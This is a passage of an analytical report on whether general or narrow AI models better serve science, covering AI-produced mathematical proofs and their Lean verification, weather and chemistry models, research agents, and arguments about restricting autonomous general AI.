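Unlike contest problems, research problems have no known solutions, and early claims that models had solved them deserved suspicion. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems from a list of those posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found published solutions that the list's keeper had missed.

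Specialised provers were supposed to help with this unreliability. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues had language models write proofs in Lean, so that a computer would catch any faulty step. They describe their work as the first large-scale test of the method on open problems. Because their provers are built on language models, it has become harder to separate specialised provers from general models.

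General models have also learned to write formal proofs. In August 2026 Anthropic set a team of Claude agents to translate the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. They finished in eleven days, and Anthropic says people wrote no Lean beyond a one-line statement of the theorem. Two years earlier, AlphaProof had needed people to translate six contest problems into Lean.

In July of the same year, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* included solutions to two Erdős problems. OpenAI's system generated the arguments, and its staff helped to formalise the proofs. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that OpenAI also credited new results in several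 fields to GPT-6 Astra, a commercial model.

The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. OpenAI credits them to an "internal frontier model" in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) put the number of problems attempted at about 4,000, which gives a success rate of roughly 9%. OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the problems attempted.

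Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost of each result at $100 to $1,000. The model made about eleven attempts per result, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result cost about $1,000 to $11,000. That is still cheap for an open problem, although it excludes the cost of training the model.

### What outsiders have checked

A proof that passes in Lean contains no faulty steps, but someone still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the theorem in the announcement. The main claims of late 2026 differ a lot on this point:

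| Claim | Machine check | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude) | Several independent checkers accepted the proof | Experts confirmed the formal statement |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory (OpenAI) | Lean proof, about a million lines | Five physicists confirmed the theorem after adding stronger tests |
| Navier–Stokes problem (OpenAI) | Lean proof | An outside team found that the code doesn't match the paper |
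| VP ≠ VNP (OpenAI and Anthropic, separately) | Both in Lean; three checkers accepted Anthropic's | No full review on public record |
| The 372 groups of results (OpenAI) | Lean proofs for about 42% | Three papers withdrawn and 14 revised within days |

The best-supported case is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of 17 million lines on 20 November. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after dozens of people had compiled the code and two separate tools had confirmed that its theorem exactly matched the one in Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics. Sutherland (2026) found in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems rest on only three axioms, all standard in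 Lean.

That makes an error very unlikely, but people don't yet understand the proof. As of December, no journal had published a full account for human readers, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his knowledge of some of the mathematics.

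The Yang–Mills result concerns the equations that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, found that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish the claim. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. The result covers only half of the prize problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that the result does not address the other half, the "mass gap", and that the physicists don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version.

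The mismatch between the code and the paper is probably harmless for Navier–Stokes, the problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen, who led the outside team, thinks the code solves the problem using a different method from the paper's.

The October manuscripts are much less certain. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* traces the three withdrawals to a single sign error. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the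 original problems.

Even if we give the unchecked work little weight, these results are far beyond Olympiad level. A single certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be enough to show this.

### Is this positive transfer?

None of these results tests whether the models are better at mathematics because they also learned biology, law and other subjects. That would require comparing the general model with a version trained only on the mathematical part of its data. Google DeepMind's Olympiad announcements report no such comparison, and OpenAI's programming paper compares general models only with a specialist built from one of them.

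Scale is an obvious alternative explanation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes and took 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that is 880,000 hours of work, or about a century. The October results each took far less computing, so the amount used while solving a problem can't explain everything, but training the model behind them had already taken a lot of computing.

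The only breadth that has visibly helped is breadth within mathematics. Early readers of the Riemann proof say that it draws on many parts of modern number theory and adapts methods from the Weil conjectures, a set of theorems about a related problem. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that several of the November results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors. A mathematics-only model could learn all of this, just as a weather model can learn from varied weather data.

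Still, general text plausibly helps. A model has to read a problem before it can solve it, and the ability to plan a long argument or notice a mistake may well carry over from other kinds of writing. Programming probably helps with Lean, which is a programming language. Two months after the Olympiad, a version of Deep Think also reached gold-medal level at a university programming contest (Lin and Cheng, 2025, *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*). This result is consistent with mathematics and programming sharing skills, but also with Google having trained the model hard on both.

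A well-funded specialist might do better in mathematics than in most sciences. The large chemistry specialists overfitted because each had limited data, but a prover can generate its own, since Lean checks which of its attempts are correct. AlphaProof already learned this way. It is still unclear how good a model must be before its own attempts are worth learning from, and whether it can reach that level without training on general text.

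### Why the cause doesn't matter to the cost

In chemistry and weather, a good specialist model already existed, or developers could often build whatever gave the pooled model its lead into a specialist. In mathematics, the argument that staying narrow loses little accuracy depends on a specialist that nobody has built yet.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general model solves 30 of 100 open problems, the best existing specialist solves 10, and a mathematics-only model with the general model's budget would also solve 30. Then there is no transfer from other domains. A rule against general models would still mean 20 fewer problems solved until somebody trained that mathematics-only model, and the loss would be permanent if nobody paid for the training.

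So the objection to a narrow-science policy can succeed in mathematics even though its first step, that training across several domains makes models more accurate, remains unproven. The policy forbids the best available model, so people who wanted to use it lose what it could do, whether its lead came from breadth, computing or better training. Evidence that the lead has nothing to do with transfer would show only that the loss could be temporary.

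How much accuracy would be lost under a real rule depends again on what the rule covers. If only the finished model had to be narrow, developers could take the strongest general base and train it further on mathematics. The step from o1 to o1-ioi suggests that this could work very well, but the result might not count as narrow. TxGemma kept some of its general knowledge after fine-tuning, and a model that can read any problem, write code and reason for hours would probably keep much more. Regulators might approve such a model if they judged it by its intended use, but not if they tested its abilities.

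A ban on broad training at every stage would reduce mathematical performance far more. It would remove the general models and probably AlphaProof too, because its training used Gemini. AlphaGeometry 2 would remain, but it only does geometry. Limits on training compute would have a similar effect on future models, since MIRI's proposed ceiling is below the amount used to train GPT-4.

Mathematics also lacks the tolerance for error that made many of the chemistry gaps harmless, because a proof either works or leaves the problem unsolved.

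The loss to the rest of science is harder to judge. OpenAI says one of its November proofs settles how fast any method can multiply large matrices, a basic operation in simulations and AI. If the proof is correct and engineers can turn it into fast software, it could save a great deal of computing. The physicist Edward Witten called the Yang–Mills proof a "very important milestone" but told Mint that it was unlikely to change how physicists work. Many of the other results may interest only specialists, and proving them ten years later would do little harm outside mathematics.

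Some mathematicians might welcome the delay. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, was excited to see the Riemann hypothesis solved but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. The Association for Human Mathematics, which objects to how AI companies are doing mathematics, has asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. A supporter of narrow AI could reasonably count these objections in the policy's favour, but they don't make the permitted models any better at proving theorems.

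## Why developers choose broad or narrow models

Companies whose language models now prove theorems also sell such models to programmers and office workers, so mathematics was at most one reason for building them. Developers in other sciences may also choose broad models for reasons other than accuracy.

Developers' own explanations suggest that accuracy was often one of several motives for these choices. Well-funded laboratories keep training broader models and presumably know what works, but their choices are good evidence for step 1 of the objection only if accuracy drove them.

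### Meta's reasons for pooling

Meta gave accuracy as a reason for building UMA, its model of atoms. Wood and colleagues argue that language and vision models improved because developers enlarged the datasets and the networks together. Pooling datasets supplies enough data to do the same in chemistry, where a single dataset is usually small. Meta told Semafor that when its researchers trained on one narrow dataset, enlarging the model brought diminishing returns.

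This is an argument for pooling if you want a very large model. Many users don't, because large models are slow. The table uses Wood and colleagues' speeds for 1,000 atoms on one H100 chip to estimate how long a simulation of a million steps would take:

| Model | Steps per second | Time for a million steps | Most atoms on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMA-S-1.2 (small) | 24 | 12 hours | Over 100,000 |
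| UMA-M (medium) | 3 | 4 days | Over 10,000 |
| UMA-L (large) | 1.6 | 7 days | Over 1,000 |

(Part of the small model's lead comes from newer software. The original small version ran at 16 steps per second, or about 17 hours.)

Wood and colleagues recommend the small model for long simulations and offer the largest mainly as a demonstration. A chemist running a long simulation might well accept a larger error to get the answer sooner. But speed isn't a reason to choose a broad model, since a narrow one with equally few active parameters should run about as fast.

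Meta's other reason is convenience. Wood and colleagues emphasise that a single model, without any fine-tuning, performs "similarly or better" than specialised ones. Even if it only matched them, many laboratories would prefer it, because their staff would have one program to install and learn instead of five. Meta's engineers also save work, since one improvement to the software speeds up predictions for molecules, metals and catalysts at once. Wood and colleagues don't quantify these savings, so we can't compare them with the differences in error.

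Meta also has ambitions outside chemistry. It announced UMA alongside work on language and neuroscience, and presented them all as progress towards "advanced machine intelligence". That goal gives Meta a reason to build broad models even where a chemist would notice no improvement.

Licensing is one of the constraints on which model people can use. Meta allows commercial use of UMA but restricts where and for what purposes people can use it. Anyone whose use falls outside those terms needs another model, however accurate UMA is.

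### Why ECMWF builds its own weather model

The European weather centre, ECMWF, has a much narrower job. In *Modelling and monitoring the Earth System*, Chantry (2026) gives its mission as global weather prediction, especially for the medium range, and monitoring of the Earth system. Its 23 member states and 12 cooperating states have no obvious reason to pay for a model that also covers catalysts, so the mission rules out most kinds of breadth before accuracy becomes a consideration.

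ECMWF could still have relied on models from other developers. It began running several of them experimentally in 2023 and published their forecasts, which helped its staff learn how such models behave. It put its own model, AIFS, into operation in February 2025 and later announced the end of the experiment in *Farewell to the external AI models*. ECMWF was choosing between its own model and other developers' models, not between a narrow model and a broad one.

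Owning the model lets ECMWF adapt it to forecasters' needs. For example, machine-learned models sometimes predict impossible values, such as negative rainfall, which forecasters used to correct afterwards. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes a final layer that keeps the outputs within physical limits. A simple version replaces negative rainfall with zero. The limits also apply during training, so the network has a smaller range of possible outputs to learn.

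AIFS still depends on ECMWF's older physics-based model. Every forecast starts from an estimate of the current weather, which ECMWF produces by combining observations with the physics model. Florian Pappenberger of ECMWF told Gizmodo that the two systems are complementary and that users decide which suits them. At the time, the physics model had the finer grid, with points 9 kilometres apart.

ECMWF has made it easier for others to stay narrow as well. In 2025 it released a training-ready version of ERA5, its record of past weather, for use with its open software, Anemoi. A national weather service can use the two to train its own model without first preparing decades of data. ECMWF is also broadening AIFS, but only into neighbouring subjects. The 2025 update added run-off, the water that flows over and through the ground into rivers, as a step towards a hydrological component.

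### Why Google DeepMind builds both kinds

Google DeepMind develops Gemini, a general language model, and continues to build models for single sciences. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026) explains how the company's science programme, which he leads, picks projects. It looks for "root node" problems, whose solutions would open up a lot of other research, and prefers those that scientists don't expect to solve by traditional methods within ten years. A team then builds "bespoke tools" for the problem.

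Protein folding met these conditions and was also well suited to machine learning. Proteins have an enormous number of possible shapes, experimenters had spent decades collecting examples, and anyone could measure how accurate a prediction was. This approach produced AlphaFold, as well as GNoME, which looks for stable crystals, and AlphaGenome, which predicts how changes in DNA affect gene regulation.

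Here the model is narrow because it was built for a narrow problem. Kohli doesn't describe funding a specialist model because it outperformed a pooled one. His team also gets some of the benefits of shared work without building a broad model. For example, it used AlphaFold to develop AlphaMissense, which predicts whether changing one amino acid in a protein is likely to cause disease.

Gemini has a different commercial purpose from AlphaFold 2. A company can sell a general assistant to almost anyone who works with text, whereas few people need to predict the shape of a protein, and Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 free of charge. A laboratory that builds a general model to sell to everyone doesn't make that choice because of a few per cent of accuracy in chemistry. So the existence of Gemini or AlphaGenome is poor evidence about whether breadth improves accuracy in chemistry.

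Drug companies use both broad and narrow models too. Google DeepMind (2025) names Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company founded in 2021, as one of the most exciting results of AlphaFold. Insilico appears to have started from an existing language model. Doing so avoids the expense of training one, which is a good reason to do it even if a specialist model trained from scratch would be as accurate.

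### General systems that use specialists as tools

Developers can combine broad and narrow models by having a general system plan the work and specialised models make the predictions. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes *agents* that work this way. An agent is a language model with a goal and a set of tools. The code around the model gives it a memory and lets it search the literature, run scientific software, and use specialised models of proteins, materials or the weather.

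For example, a biologist might ask an agent for an enzyme that breaks down a certain plastic. The agent could work as follows:

1. Search published papers for enzymes that act on similar plastics.
2. Propose changes to their amino acids.
3. Send each new sequence to a specialist that predicts its structure.
4. Discard the sequences whose predicted structures look wrong or unreliable.
5. Write up the best candidates for testing in a laboratory.

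Only step 3 uses the specialist model, and the accuracy of the structures depends on that model. The general model does the reading, planning and writing.

Google DeepMind's main example of an agent in biology is its Co-Scientist, in which several copies of a language model propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked it how some bacteria spread resistance to antibiotics, a question his team had spent most of a decade answering. Within two days it listed five explanations, the first of which matched his team's unpublished one.

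In another case, Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He picked two candidates and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs worked and neither of his did. This is promising but could easily be luck. If two of the five drugs work, three picked at random would include both 3 times in 10.

Both cases compare the agent with a person, so they don't measure how much specialist tools add. That would require testing one agent on the same problems with and without its tools, and Google DeepMind's account of these cases includes no such test. The company does suggest that better connections to specialised models could help agents produce ideas that are original and sound.

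If a regulator banned the general part of this arrangement, the biologist could still send sequences to the structure predictor herself and get the same predictions. The policy cost, as defined so far, counts only error, so it would be zero. But she would lose time, because she would have to read the papers and write the code.

The loss would be greater for the many scientists who can't program well enough to connect a predictor to their own data. Without an agent, they might never obtain the specialist model's prediction, however accurate it is. Matej Balog of Google DeepMind says that agents let researchers do things "they couldn't do at all before". A simpler program for running the specialist model could restore some of this access.

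### Are agents risky because they are useful?

A more sweeping objection to narrow AI, which doesn't depend on accuracy, came up on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. Guy Raveh had suggested in a comment that most of AI's contributions to science came from tools like AlphaFold, while most of the problems came from language models. If so, society could speed up the development of tools like AlphaFold and slow down that of language models.

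Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, had argued for faster AI development, and he rejected this compromise in a reply. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Medical progress depends on the whole economy, including manufacturing and distribution as well as research.
2. Better medical AI alone therefore won't be enough to cure cancer or reverse ageing.
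3. AI would help far more if it could stand in for workers in many different jobs.
4. An AI that can do so is dangerous because of that same ability, so making it safe also makes it less useful.

He illustrates the first point with MRI scanners. Spending more on medical research in 1925 wouldn't have produced them, because the scanners also depended on facilities in other industries, such as large plants for liquefying helium.

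If Barnett is right, a policy of keeping scientific AI narrow would give up most of what AI could offer, even if a specialist model matched the best multi-domain model on every benchmark.

The economics of research gives his first two points some support. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into four stages and write its productivity as

ω = α × β × γ × δ,

where α stands for finding questions, β for having ideas, γ for designing solutions and δ for testing them. A tool like AlphaFold mainly helps with design. If testing is very slow, δ is small and keeps the whole product low.

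But slow stages hold back general agents too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developing a drug takes ten years: one to work out a protein's structure and design a molecule, three for other desk work, and six for experiments and clinical trials. A specialist that made the first year's work instant would save one year. An agent that made all the desk work instant would save four. Barnett is right that the agent saves more, but the six years of experiments and trials remain in both cases. Google DeepMind expects the same problem, since agents produce ideas easily but cells still take time to grow.

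Agrawal and colleagues cite a similar calculation by the economist Chad Jones for the economy as a whole. If thinking work makes up about a third of output, and other work can't easily replace it or be replaced by it, doing all the thinking instantly and for nothing would multiply output by

1 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 1.5.

A 50% increase would be enormous, but physical work would still be the limit. The MRI example fits this pattern because somebody has to build the helium plants.

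### What AlphaFold has delivered

Barnett's view also depends on a prediction that AlphaFold will do much less for human health than general agents will. AlphaFold 2 has been available since 2021, long enough for economists to measure some of its effects.

Scientists certainly use it. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, estimate that 218,000 articles incorporate elements of AlphaFold 2 into their methods. They compared work that builds on it with ordinary research in structural biology:

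| Outcome | Difference for work building on AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|
| Protein structures that researchers solve by experiment and submit | 45–49% more |
| Papers published | 2.5% more per researcher, 5.1% more per laboratory |
| Researchers publishing on disease | 9.3% more likely |
| Citation in a patent | 22.6–34.2% more likely |
| Citation in a clinical article | Twice as likely for papers, no increase for researchers |

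The gains in publications and patents were about the same as for other leading developments in structural biology. The figures are also only associations, and ambitious researchers may adopt new tools sooner and would have produced more anyway. The study reduces this problem by matching researchers on their earlier records. The Innovation Growth Lab, which carried out the study, acknowledges support from Google DeepMind.

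A second study comes closer to measuring cause and effect. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, used the fact that AlphaFold 2 revealed little about proteins whose structures experimenters had already solved. In a database of 570,000 important proteins, only 8% had a solved structure. The economists compared how research on the two groups changed after the release:

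relative change = (unsolved after ÷ unsolved before) ÷ (solved after ÷ solved before) − 1.

One estimate of the logarithm of this ratio was 0.201, which means a relative rise of 22% (e^0.201 − 1). Across three ways of counting papers, basic research on unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to research on solved ones. By 2024 the rise had reached 35 to 40%.

This measures where scientists direct their attention, not how much science they do. If papers on unsolved proteins rose from 100 to 110 while papers on solved ones fell from 100 to 92, the relative rise would be about 20%, but the total would grow by only two papers.

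Hill and Stein also found that the overall rate at which experimenters solve structures has barely changed. This is compatible with the 45–49% increase in the other study, because AlphaFold's users can submit more structures than other researchers while the field's total stays level, for instance if the most active laboratories adopted it first. Experimenters do seem to work differently now, as more of them use a predicted structure as a starting point for interpreting their data.

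So far the benefits haven't visibly reached drug development. Hill and Stein counted laboratory tests of whether small molecules act on each protein, an early step towards a drug, and found no shift towards proteins with newly predicted structures. The estimate is imprecise, covers only three years and leaves out most of what companies do in private. Hill and Stein doubt that experimenters had already solved the structures of all the proteins worth targeting, because as many as 4,500 human proteins may be suitable targets and approved drugs act on only about 15% of them. They think it more likely that biologists must first learn what the proteins with newly predicted structures do.

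This supports Barnett's claim that one excellent tool can't take a discovery all the way to patients. It gives less support to his comparison, because AlphaFold's effects have been measured, while those of general agents are still mostly forecast.

Developers can also build models between these extremes. Richardson (2026), in *AI and science are colliding. How will they fuse?*, suggests that larger effects may require tools that handle several related tasks and fit better into laboratory work, and gives AlphaFold 3 as an example. A rule that defined domains broadly enough would allow such tools, and none of them would need to replace workers across the economy.

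### Aguirre's answer

Aguirre thinks general systems can be useful without most of their danger. He objects only to the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, so scientists could keep a capable general assistant if it didn't act for long without direction.

It is hard to say how much an assistant would lose under such a limit. Co-Scientist spent up to two days on Penadés's problem. A regulator might well consider that strongly autonomous, which could put Co-Scientist in Aguirre's strictest category, though a version that stopped for approval at each stage might not fall into it. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist interviewed by Google DeepMind, expects scientists to begin their day by reviewing work that agents did overnight. An agent that had to wait for approval would get much less done by morning, though it could still help during the day.

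Barnett is probably right that removing autonomy makes agents less useful, but this doesn't show that the loss is as large as the reduction in danger. To judge that, we would need to know how often people must step in to make an agent safe enough, and how much work it can still do with those interruptions.

Usefulness and safety can conflict in narrow tools too. Hill and Stein say that Google DeepMind and its partner, the European laboratory EMBL, left viral proteins out of the AlphaFold database for safety reasons. That made the database less useful to people who study viruses, but everyone else kept the predictions they needed. Dangerous uses are harder to separate out in an agent that can take on almost any job.
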